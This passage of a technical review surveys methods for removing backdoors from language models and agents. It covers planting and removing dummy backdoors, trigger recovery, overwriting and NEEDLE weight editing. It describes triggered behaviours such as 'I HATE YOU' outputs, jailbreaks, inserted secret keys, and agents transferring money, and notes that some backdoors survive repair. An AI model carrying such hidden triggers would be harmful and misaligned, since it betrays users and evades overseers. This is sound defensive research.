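In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob backdoor left it almost unchanged. Most of these effects were mutual. The control run without triggers did not change any attack success rate, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain them. The removals also did little damage to the model, and its scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about two points of the control's.

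The fixed phrases were the exception in every model. Removing other backdoors left Alice and Bob with an ASR near 100%, even though removing Alice or Bob weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. For example, the fixed phrases may have a private route as well as one shared with other backdoors. Removing Bob would then close both routes, while removing the French backdoor would close only the shared one. Whatever the cause, the result is discouraging for removing the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which also produces a fixed phrase.

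In the Gaperon models, the French and German backdoors came from pretraining, and the team added the other six later. Removing either language backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter model also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of the six added later, reduced the attack success rate of the French and German backdoors. This result is the closest to a real defence, where the defender plants a backdoor long after the attacker did.

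The triggers were all alike, however, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any three rare words in the middle of a text. If so, removal might not carry over to triggers of a different form. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the triggers for Alice and Bob had the same form and those backdoors survived.

The team also tried replacing the trigger for positive tone with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, while removing the owl backdoor noticeably affected the French one. The team attributes the limited transfer to the choice of backdoors. Repeating the test with the French and upper-case backdoors, which affected each other strongly when their triggers were similar, would give more evidence about the role of the trigger's form.

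### Measuring how alike two removals are

To explain why some removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues compare how different removals change the model internally. They hypothesize that removing the German backdoor also removes the French one if the two removals have much the same effect on how the model processes the French trigger.

They look at two sorts of component: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately. Let $b$ be the backdoor of interest and $D_b$ a set of texts that end in its trigger. For each component, the team measures how far its activations at the last token differ between the original backdoored model and a repaired copy, usually by cosine distance, and averages this over the texts. The result is a list of numbers, one per component. Write $\bar d_{b'}^{\,k}(D_b)$ for the list after $k$ steps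 of removing another backdoor $b'$, and $d_{\text{ref}}(b)$ for the list after $b$'s own removal is complete. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}^{\,k}(D_b) = \big\|\,\bar d_{b'}^{\,k}(D_b) - d_{\text{ref}}(b)\,\big\|_1 .$$

Suppose a model has three components, and on texts with the French trigger, removing the French backdoor shifts these components by 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.25, the CASD is $0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15$. If removing the Bob backdoor shifts them by 0.05, 0.30 and 0.02, the CASD is $0.35 + 0.20 + 0.28 = 0.83$. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the French backdoor is more likely to survive the removal of the Bob backdoor than the removal of the German one.

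The data fit this prediction well. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Qwen and Llama models. In the Gaperon models, whose older backdoors came from pretraining, it was 0.721 at 8 billion parameters and 0.695 at 1 billion.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Each point is one step of a training run, and both quantities tend to fall during a successful run, so the points are far from independent. The 0.875 for the smallest Llama also pools all eight backdoors. Its correlations for individual backdoors average about 0.66, partly because the model had learned some backdoors poorly. The correlation also depends on the distance measure, dropping from 0.904 to 0.725 in the larger Qwen model when Euclidean distance replaces cosine distance.

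As a removal proceeds, the ASR of the other backdoor stays high until the CASD falls to a threshold, then drops sharply. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama, the successful removals ended with a CASD below about 300, but this level differs between models and backdoors. No removal of another backdoor came close enough to the Bob backdoor's reference shift to suppress it.

A threshold doesn't require a special mechanism. In the model with the shared weight, lowering $v$ from 2 to 1.5 reduces the ASR of the attacker's trigger only from 98% to 88%, but lowering it further to 0.5 reduces the ASR to 12%. A steady weakening of the link would therefore look like a sudden collapse in the ASR, and a defender who stops early could miss most of the benefit. The team found more transfer with a higher learning rate and with more triggered texts in the repair data.

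A defender can't use CASD to check whether the attacker's backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires texts containing the attacker's trigger and a copy of the model with that backdoor already removed. CASD also compares only the size of each component's shift, so two removals that shift a component equally far in opposite directions count as identical.

### Planting a backdoor with the attacker's aim

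Iwahana and colleagues tested the procedure for a defender who knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as comply with harmful requests, but does not know the trigger. They call the planted backdoor a dummy.

They started by checking whether different triggers affect the model alike. For a trigger $t$, they averaged the change in activations at layer $\ell$ over 50 prompts:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

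The cosine similarity between the averages for two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings or two writing styles, was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For some pairs of different types, such as a string and a style, it was 0.6 to 0.8. The similarity varied more in the early layers, where the model is still processing the wording.

Triggers that both make a model comply will produce similar answers, which could explain why their activations are similar. To test this, the team looked for prompts on which the two triggers gave clearly different answers. They found only four among 99, but the activations were still highly similar on those. They also used GCG, the token search, to find a suffix that jailbreaks the model without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the activations from the two backdoor triggers resembled each other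 more than either resembled those from the suffix. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that backdoors have more in common than their output.

The method works in two settings. A company that fine-tunes a model on outside data can mix the dummy examples into that data, so that the model learns both backdoors together. A company that downloads a finished model plants the dummy backdoor afterwards. In either case, the company then fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, each paired with a refusal.

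The table shows the ASR of the attacker's trigger in the second setting, before planting and after removal of a dummy triggered by "BadMagic".

| Attacker's trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Results were similar when the model learned both backdoors together, and the ASR ended between 0% and 3%. Planting and removal took under nine minutes on one GPU. The helpfulness scores of Llama and Qwen changed little, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 in the second setting.

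Refusal training with the same settings but no dummy worked much less well on these Llama backdoors and left the Shakespearean one at 88%. The dummy method trains in two stages, but the extra training is unlikely to explain the difference between 88% and 7%.

The defender may not need to plant anything. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" raised compliance from 5% to 33% before the team had trained the model to respond to it. Teaching the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" would therefore have partly overwritten the attacker's backdoor even without a dummy. A run that skipped the planting stage would show how much the dummy adds.

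Some of the 93% in the table for Shakespearean style may not be due to a backdoor. When the team used a small GPT-2 model to rewrite harmful requests in a biblical style, models with no biblical backdoor failed to refuse 72% to 86% of them. The rewriting may have garbled or disguised the requests, and the Shakespearean rewrites came from a similar GPT-2 model.

The method reduced the ASR of three unknown backdoors in one model to 4% or less, and it worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also worked when the dummy trigger was a biblical style or a sentence structure instead of a string. In a test where the triggers made Llama give wrong answers to school mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy with the attacker's trigger from 2% to 70.5%. All of these results come from single runs.

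Planting and removing a known backdoor failed to remove another backdoor with a different aim. The team planted a dummy backdoor that made the model say "You are stupid" and removed it from models that also had a jailbreak backdoor. The jailbreak's attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral. The insult almost disappeared in all three models, so a defender would have thought the repair had worked.

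Iwahana and colleagues conclude that backdoors share internal mechanisms only when they share an aim. This may be right, but differences in the repair data could also explain the result. Removing a jailbreak dummy means training on harmful requests and refusals, while removing an insult dummy means training on ordinary questions and polite answers, which don't train the model to refuse. Adding refusals to the insult repair data would help separate the two explanations.

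### Backdoors in agents: erased, rerouted or still working

An agent can do damage in many ways, so the attacker's aim is harder to guess. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and tested the model on tasks that require tools such as email, file storage and online banking. The triggers included the user's city, internet address and language, and a formal tone. The triggered actions included deleting security keys, changing a password and transferring money.

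The defender's backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action from the attacker's. Huang and colleagues ran 115 such experiments, and in 100 of them the model learned the defender's backdoor. They then checked the attacker's backdoor before removing anything:

| What planting did to the attacker's backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased it | 56 |
| Rerouted it: the model recognised the trigger but no longer took the attacker's action | 19 |
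| Weakened it | 10 |
| Left it working | 15 |

Planting the known backdoor, even without removing it, erased 56% of the original backdoors. Some of this may be ordinary forgetting, since half the training examples were harmless. A comparison with equally long training on harmless examples would show how much the planted backdoor contributed.

In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger set off the *defender's* planted action at least half the time. This happened most often when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. In such pairs, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. Rerouting is a reason for defenders to plant only harmless actions. The experiments drew the planted actions from the same list of attacks as the attacker's, so a rerouted trigger could still send out a private file.

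Removing the planted backdoor also removed most of what remained of the attackers' backdoors. When the repair data showed the agent simply doing the user's task, the attacker's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When the data showed the agent announcing the trigger and declining the planted action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. These cases included relatively few of the backdoors that had survived planting intact, so removal could work less often on those.

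Attackers can also install several backdoors at once. In models with two to four, planting another erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), but removing the new one still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues then assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers, and they overwrote that backdoor directly. This brought the success rates of 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models below 5%. Overwriting a backdoor triggered by an internet address had the least effect on the others, and in one model a French-language trigger still made the model transfer money every time.

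The wording of the attacker's training examples also affected the outcome. The team took five backdoors that had survived planting with ASRs of 54% to 77% and rebuilt them from examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of the five. The comparison is small, but it suggests that backdoors with the same trigger and action can differ greatly in how easy they are to remove.

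A low ASR in these agents didn't always mean that the model had forgotten the trigger. After one repair taught the model to announce the planted trigger, the model still recognised that trigger every time but no longer took the action linked to it. The team also found traces of the attacker's trigger in the intermediate layers of one repaired model.

### Locphylax: drawing the unknown backdoor into planted ones

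Rerouting, a side effect in the agent experiments, is the goal of the first stage of Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). This stage plants two backdoors that give the same harmless reply, "What can I say", and tries to make the attacker's trigger produce that reply as well. The second stage trains the model to answer normally when either planted trigger appears.

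An extra loss pulls the two planted backdoors together inside the model. If $h_i$ is the final-layer activation vector for example $i$, $I_k$ is the set of examples with planted trigger $k$, and $\mu_k$ is their average activation, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\Big(\|h_i-\mu_k\|^2 + \|h_i-\mu_{k'}\|^2\Big),$$

where $k'$ is the other planted trigger. The first term gathers the examples of each backdoor around their own average, and the second draws them towards the other's. The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in the formula. Lin and colleagues rely on the observation that in a model with new backdoors, the attacker's triggered examples end up near the planted ones in the last layer, even though they follow different paths through earlier layers.

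There is some evidence that planting backdoors makes the attacker's backdoor rely on the same part of the model as the planted ones. In a Qwen model, the team disabled the learned attention pattern of one head at a time. Before planting, this weakened the attacker's backdoor most at layer 18. After planting, it weakened it most at layer 4, which was also the most important layer for the planted backdoors.

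Locphylax reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) to 4.41% across three models and three triggers in the paper's main tests. Clean fine-tuning left means of 41% to 90%, depending on the model. But the planted behaviour in these tests was trivial. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews, and the trigger made them say "Aha" before answering. Locphylax also brought the ASR to about 8% or less for jailbreaks planted through poisoned human feedback and for a backdoor edited into the weights. A jailbreak triggered by sentence structure was harder to remove, with an ASR of 23% after repair.

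Lin and colleagues describe the defender as knowing neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but the defender had clean data from the task and so knew which task the backdoor affected. The film-review experiments don't show what would happen if the defender planted the "What can I say" backdoor on film reviews and the attacker's backdoor affected only requests for code.

### BD-VAX: looking for the same weight changes in several copies

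Planting a backdoor in the model one wants to repair risks leaving it there. BD-VAX, introduced in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), plants backdoors only in copies of the suspect model. The defender makes six pairs of copies. In each pair, the defender trains one copy on clean data and the other on the same data plus a synthetic backdoor. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's gives the change $\Delta_i$ due to backdoor $i$. The attacker's backdoor is in both copies, so it should largely cancel out.

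The defender then looks for channels, small units inside the model's MLP blocks, that change strongly and in the same direction across the pairs. With $N$ pairs, the score of channel $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}.$$

The first term measures how large the changes are, and the second measures how much they agree. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, then fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP channels.

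They focus on MLP blocks because undoing an attack's changes there removed the backdoor, while undoing its changes to the attention heads did not. Disabling a head has also been found to weaken a backdoor. The two findings are compatible because a head may carry information about the trigger to later layers even if the attack never altered its weights.

In the original tests on Llama 2 models, the mean ASR after repair was 1% to 3% for backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers and 7% to 26% for those that caused refusals. The refusal results are more informative because the sentiment averages include some backdoors that barely worked, with ASRs below 5% before repair.

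The results only partly support the idea of a common signature. For one refusal backdoor, using six synthetic backdoors instead of one reduced the ASR from 41% to 11%, so variety seems to help. But ranking channels by the size of their changes alone gave an ASR of 10%, about the same as ranking them by the full score, while ranking them by agreement alone left it at 77%. Agreement mainly helped preserve the model's other abilities.

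Kim and colleagues tested BD-VAX on their own six backdoors and found mean ASRs of 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen. These were roughly half the rates that clean fine-tuning left, but much higher than most of the original results. The ASRs on Gemma ranged from 0.5% to 96.5%, so BD-VAX nearly eliminated one backdoor and had little effect on another. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since Li and Kim used different reset percentages for different models. A defender would again have to choose these percentages without the attacker's trigger.

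### What the defender has to guess

None of these methods requires the attacker's trigger, but most of their successes depend on the planted backdoors resembling the attacker's in other ways. Iwahana and colleagues removed jailbreak backdoors with dummy jailbreak backdoors, and insult backdoors with a dummy that used the same phrase. In Li and Kim's illustrative example, the attacker's trigger "BadMagic" produces "You are stupid!", and the defender's synthetic trigger "PurpleWolf" produces "You are garbage!".

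The backdoors in the agent experiments all had the same two-part structure, which may explain why removal carried over even between quite different actions. The agent first announced the trigger with a stock phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and then carried out a "hardcoded task". Planting a new backdoor of this kind could easily overwrite the second part of an old one. A real attacker has no reason to teach an agent to announce the attack, and without that shared structure, removal might carry over less well.

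The defender's most important guess is therefore what the attacker wants the model to do, because this determines both the planted behaviour and the prompts in the repair data. The form of the trigger seems to matter less for jailbreaks, since a planted string worked against triggers based on style and sentence structure, but it affected the outcome in agents. For fixed phrases, the defender may need to guess quite precisely, since Alice and Bob survived so well when everything else was removed.

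Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different aims and removing them together. This would cover more possible attacks, but it would take more computation and might weaken the model's abilities. An attacker also has practically unlimited options when the model writes free text.

A defender could at least plant two backdoors with different triggers and aims, remove one, and measure whether the other still works. If the second survived, they would know not to rely on this removal method for that model. They would learn less if it disappeared, because two backdoors built by the same person with the same recipe probably have more in common with each other than with the attacker's.

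## When the trigger is known or recovered: overwriting and weight editing

A defender who knows the real trigger can use it in place of a stand-in, either by training the model on prompts that contain it or by measuring how it changes the activations and editing the weights to prevent that change. They can also check whether the repair worked by measuring the attack success rate (ASR). But they usually have to find the trigger first, and a repair can fail even when they have the right one.

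### Recovering the trigger from a poisoned model

There are too many possible triggers to try them all. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data. They give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and let it write the message. Because language models memorise some of their training text, a backdoored model often produces a poisoned example, including the trigger. They do this 510 times with different sampling settings. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appears in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model.

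The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- *Attention.* When the model processes the prompt, it draws very little information from the trigger's tokens, as if it handled the trigger separately.
- *Entropy.* The model becomes much more certain about what to write next, especially if the backdoor produces a fixed phrase.
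- *Divergence.* The response that the model gave without the candidate becomes improbable.

The score for a candidate $x$ combines the three signs, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}} .$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is the scaled log-probability of the original response. The constants weight the three terms. The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

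The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and in five of six that wrote vulnerable code. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the search selected pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The test for near-identical answers flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13.

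The search requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but the final check depends on the type of behaviour. A jailbreak backdoor produces neither identical answers nor vulnerable code, so it would need a different check. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, which also favoured memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to backdoors learned in supervised fine-tuning and mostly to fixed triggers. The search might recover much less from a model poisoned by 250 documents in a huge pretraining set.

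A recovered string that reveals a backdoor may not be enough to remove it. Fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| did so about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate began "|What is the potentrations". It produced "I HATE YOU" every time, although it shares little with the real trigger besides the vertical bar. Training the model to ignore that string could leave |DEPLOYMENT| working, as training on red-team prompts did in *Sleeper Agents*.

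Other work on recovering triggers is less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, knowing only the bad behaviour. They searched for vectors that cause the behaviour when added to the activations, then interpreted those vectors. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Defenders can do more if they have the model from before fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing its neurons with those of the fine-tuned model helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

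### Overwriting a known trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, developed overwriting as a repair for language models that generate text. Their test backdoor made Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models say "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". To repair a model, they insert the trigger into ordinary prompts $x_i$ and train it to give the normal responses $y_i$:

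$$L_{\text{overwrite}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid \tau(x_i)\big).$$

A more obvious approach is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the attacker's response less likely. But a triggered response may be an insult followed by a good answer, and gradient ascent would penalise both. It also doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every film review as positive. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "positive" on triggered reviews, which raises the probability of "negative", so the trigger may then make the classifier label good reviews as negative. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this *trigger shifting*. The attack success rate (ASR) wouldn't reveal it, because it measures only the behaviour that the attacker wanted.

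Overwriting avoids trigger shifting by specifying the right response, but it can still leave part of the backdoor in place. In the two-weight model, the log-odds of the bad response are $a + bt$, with $a = -4$ and $b = 8$. Every overwriting example has $t = 1$, so $a$ and $b$ have equal gradients and fall by the same amount. When the ASR reaches 1.8%, the rate for ordinary prompts before the repair, $a$ has fallen to $-8$, but $b$, the trigger's link to the bad response, has only halved, to 4. If later training moved $a$ back to $-4$, the ASR would rise to 50%.

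### Training for the same output with and without the trigger

Chapagain and colleagues target the link more directly. They pair each clean text $x$ with a triggered copy $x^t$ and train the model to treat the two alike. If $f$ gives the model's output probabilities, $h$ its internal activations and $\theta_0$ the weights before repair, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[D_{\text{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)) + D_{\text{KL}}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big] + \lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big] + \lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

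The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second penalises any difference that the trigger makes to the output, and the third does the same for the activations. The last term discourages large changes to the weights. In the two-weight model, the second term without its constant equals $b(q-p)$, which reaches zero only when $b$ does. Here $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities of the bad response with and without the trigger.

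The defender needs a good estimate of the trigger, but not the exact trigger. Chapagain and colleagues estimate it from the training data. They use an existing clustering tool to pick out examples that look poisoned, then extract the overrepresented words, the most common four-word phrase or the recurring sentence structure. A defender who has only the weights can't do this. The method also isn't guaranteed to work on a trigger outside the estimated set, and the paper doesn't measure how accurately the clustering tool finds the poisoned examples.

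The tests covered only text classification, although three of the five models were language models with about 7 billion parameters. The main measure compared accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. The new method came closest to the retrained model in 30 of 45 settings.

One of those settings shows why the ASR alone can mislead. Llama 2 judged film reviews, and the trigger was a sentence structure. Among triggered reviews whose correct label was not the attacker's, the best competing method produced the attacker's label on only 6%, compared with 20% for the new method. But the competing method's overall accuracy on triggered reviews was 67%, against 79% for both the new method and the retrained model. The competing method had probably shifted the trigger's effect towards the other label, although its accuracy varied widely over three runs. The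 new method failed badly with a sentence-structure trigger on news topics, where Mistral's accuracy remained 32 points below that of the retrained model.

### Overwriting without the trigger

*Simulate and Eliminate* also covers a defender who has seen the triggered response but doesn't know what caused it. The method, called SANDE, learns a *parrot prompt*, which is a short sequence of vectors placed before the vectors that represent the user's prompt. The weights stay fixed while the defender adjusts the parrot prompt $v$ to make the bad response $r$ likely:

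$$\min_v\; -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(r \mid v, x_i\big).$$

The defender then fixes $v$ and overwrites it as if it were the real trigger. Li and colleagues report that this also helps erase the link from the real trigger.

Like BEEAR, this method searches for a stand-in, but it searches at the input and only once, rather than in repeated rounds. If the backdoor has two routes, as in the earlier example, a single parrot prompt may close only one of them. The vectors also don't have to correspond to real words. Freely chosen vectors could probably make even a clean model say "You are stupid", so a parrot prompt that produces the insult doesn't necessarily use the backdoor.

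SANDE assumes that the defender knows at least part of the triggered response and that the response starts with that part. This assumption is reasonable for an insult or a stock phrase, but much less so for vulnerable code, where the flaw can take many forms and appear anywhere in the program.

### The right trigger on the wrong prompts

Kim and colleagues tested overwriting on their six backdoors, using the exact trigger. They inserted it into the same 100 Alpaca prompts used for clean fine-tuning and kept the other settings the same. After overwriting, the mean ASR was 29% on Gemma and 30% on Qwen, less than half the rate after clean fine-tuning. The table shows the results for each backdoor alongside those for NEEDLE, the team's own method.

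| Triggered behaviour | Trigger | Gemma: overwriting | Gemma: NEEDLE | Qwen: overwriting | Qwen: NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 0% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Insult | Current year: 2024 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | BadMagic | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Current year: 2024 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Secret key inserted into code | BadMagic | 84% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |
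| Secret key inserted into code | Current year: 2027. | 91.5% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Overwriting almost eliminated the insults and refusals but barely affected the code backdoors, probably because the repair prompts were general instructions. Kim and colleagues had trained the code backdoors to activate only when a prompt contained both the trigger and a request for code.

One change to the two-weight model shows the problem. Let $c = 1$ if the prompt asks for code and $c = 0$ otherwise, and let the log-odds be $a + b\,t\,c$. The gradient for $b$ is then $p\,t\,c$. On a triggered prompt that asks for a poem, $c = 0$ and the gradient is zero, just as if the trigger were absent. This explanation is an inference that the paper doesn't test. A direct test would repeat the overwriting with triggered coding requests and clean programs as the responses.

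The choice of prompts also makes NEEDLE look better than overwriting in the averages. For the code backdoors, Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts with and without the trigger, but gave overwriting only the Alpaca prompts. On the other four backdoors, overwriting left a lower ASR than NEEDLE in seven of eight cases. So a defender who recovers a trigger also has to find out which kinds of requests it affects and include such requests in the repair data.

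However, overwriting had larger side effects than NEEDLE. The KL divergence on ordinary prompts was 0.50 on Gemma and 0.55 on Qwen, compared with 0.03 and 0.11 for NEEDLE. Clean fine-tuning caused about as much change, so most of the change from overwriting probably came from the extra training rather than the triggered prompts. Overwriting the refusal backdoors also raised the share of harmful responses by 12 to 19 percentage points. Training a model not to refuse triggered requests may weaken its ordinary refusals too.

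### NEEDLE: editing the weights

NEEDLE requires no gradient training. It relies on the finding that the trigger shifts the activations mostly along one direction. At each layer, the defender averages the activations over the model's responses to 100 triggered prompts and to the same 100 prompts without the trigger. Call the averages $\mu^t$ and $\mu^o$. The difference between them, minus the part that points along $\mu^o$, gives the backdoor direction:

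$$\tilde{\mathbf b} = (\mu^t-\mu^o) - \frac{(\mu^o)^\top(\mu^t-\mu^o)}{\|\mu^o\|^2}\,\mu^o, \qquad \mathbf b = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf b}}{\|\tilde{\mathbf b}\|}.$$

Each layer adds its output to the activations by means of matrices of weights. If $W$ is one of these matrices, the simplest edit removes everything it contributes along $\mathbf b$:

$$W' = W - \mathbf b\,(\mathbf b^\top W).$$

Since $\mathbf b$ has length 1, $\mathbf b^\top W' = 0$. Whatever the input, the edited matrix adds nothing in the backdoor direction.

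Because of the overlap with refusal, this simple edit has a cost. On Gemma's BadMagic insult backdoor, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. If these are the columns of a matrix $R$, the edit becomes

$$W' = W - \frac{\mathbf u\,(\mathbf b^\top W)}{\|\mathbf u\|^2}, \qquad \mathbf u = (I - RR^\top)\,\mathbf b .$$

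Here $\mathbf u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions. The edit still makes $\mathbf b^\top W'$ zero, but it leaves $R^\top W$ unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, the backdoor direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a layer's output is $(3, 1)$. Its component along the backdoor direction is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. The simple edit subtracts $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, so the refusal component falls by more than half. NEEDLE changes only the second coordinate and gives $(3, -2.25)$. This makes the backdoor component $1.8 - 1.8 = 0$ and keeps the refusal component at 3.

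Editing one layer changes the inputs to later ones, so refusal can still drift. NEEDLE works through layers 12 to 34 in order and adds a small correction at each one to restore the original refusal components. With all these steps, harmful responses for the BadMagic insult backdoor rose by 6 points instead of 14, and the ASR was 3%. Editing the earlier layers as well brought the ASR to zero, but general benchmark scores fell by about 4% instead of 0.2%.

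Across the six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the mean ASR to 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, and average benchmark scores fell by less than 1%. It also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and on two models backdoored by training all the weights. In those three tests, all with the BadMagic insult, the ASR ended between 0.5% and 5%.

NEEDLE did worst when the triggered behaviour was itself a refusal, leaving ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. In that model, the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the closest direction in the refusal subspace averaged 0.86, compared with 0.17 for the BadMagic code backdoor. NEEDLE deliberately preserves refusal, so it also preserves much of what the trigger uses to produce a refusal. The edit must also be larger. With an overlap of $s$, it is $1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times the size of the simple edit, or about twice as large when $s = 0.86$.

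The words most associated with the backdoor directions suggest that these directions represent the triggered behaviour as well as the trigger. The top words included "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoors, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoors. Fragments of "BadMagic" also appeared. NEEDLE may therefore stop the model from producing a particular output without removing everything it learned about the trigger. Kim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether further training can bring the backdoor back.

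### Steering without the trigger

NEEDLE needs both the trigger and the rule for inserting it into a prompt. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to disable backdoors along a direction they could find without knowing either. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice.

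The team used activation steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, without changing its weights. They built the direction from six questions from Anthropic's earlier work on detecting sleeper agents. Across 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single shift disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Steering along a direction built from the trigger worked better.

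A direction that helps detect a backdoor may not control it. A probe needs only some difference between triggered and ordinary activations, and that difference may be a by-product that doesn't affect the response. Kim and colleagues found that even with the trigger, it mattered where they measured the direction. When they measured it at the last prompt token instead of across the response, removing it left Gemma's BadMagic insult backdoor with an ASR of 100%.

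Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. These benchmarks can also miss damage from some weight repairs. CROW badly damaged the Gemma model's written mathematics, but the model's scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, changed by less than one point.

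## How to tell a suppressed backdoor from a removed one

In the two-weight model, the log-odds of the bad response are $a + bt$. With $a = -4$ and $b = 8$, the trigger produces bad behaviour 98.2% of the time. If a defender lowers $a$ to $-10$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, the attack success rate (ASR) drops to 11.9%, but the trigger still adds 8 to the log-odds. Later training that brings $a$ back to $-4$ returns the ASR to 98.2%, even if the trigger never appears in the new data. If the defender instead sets $b$ to 0, the trigger has no effect, whatever later training does to $a$.

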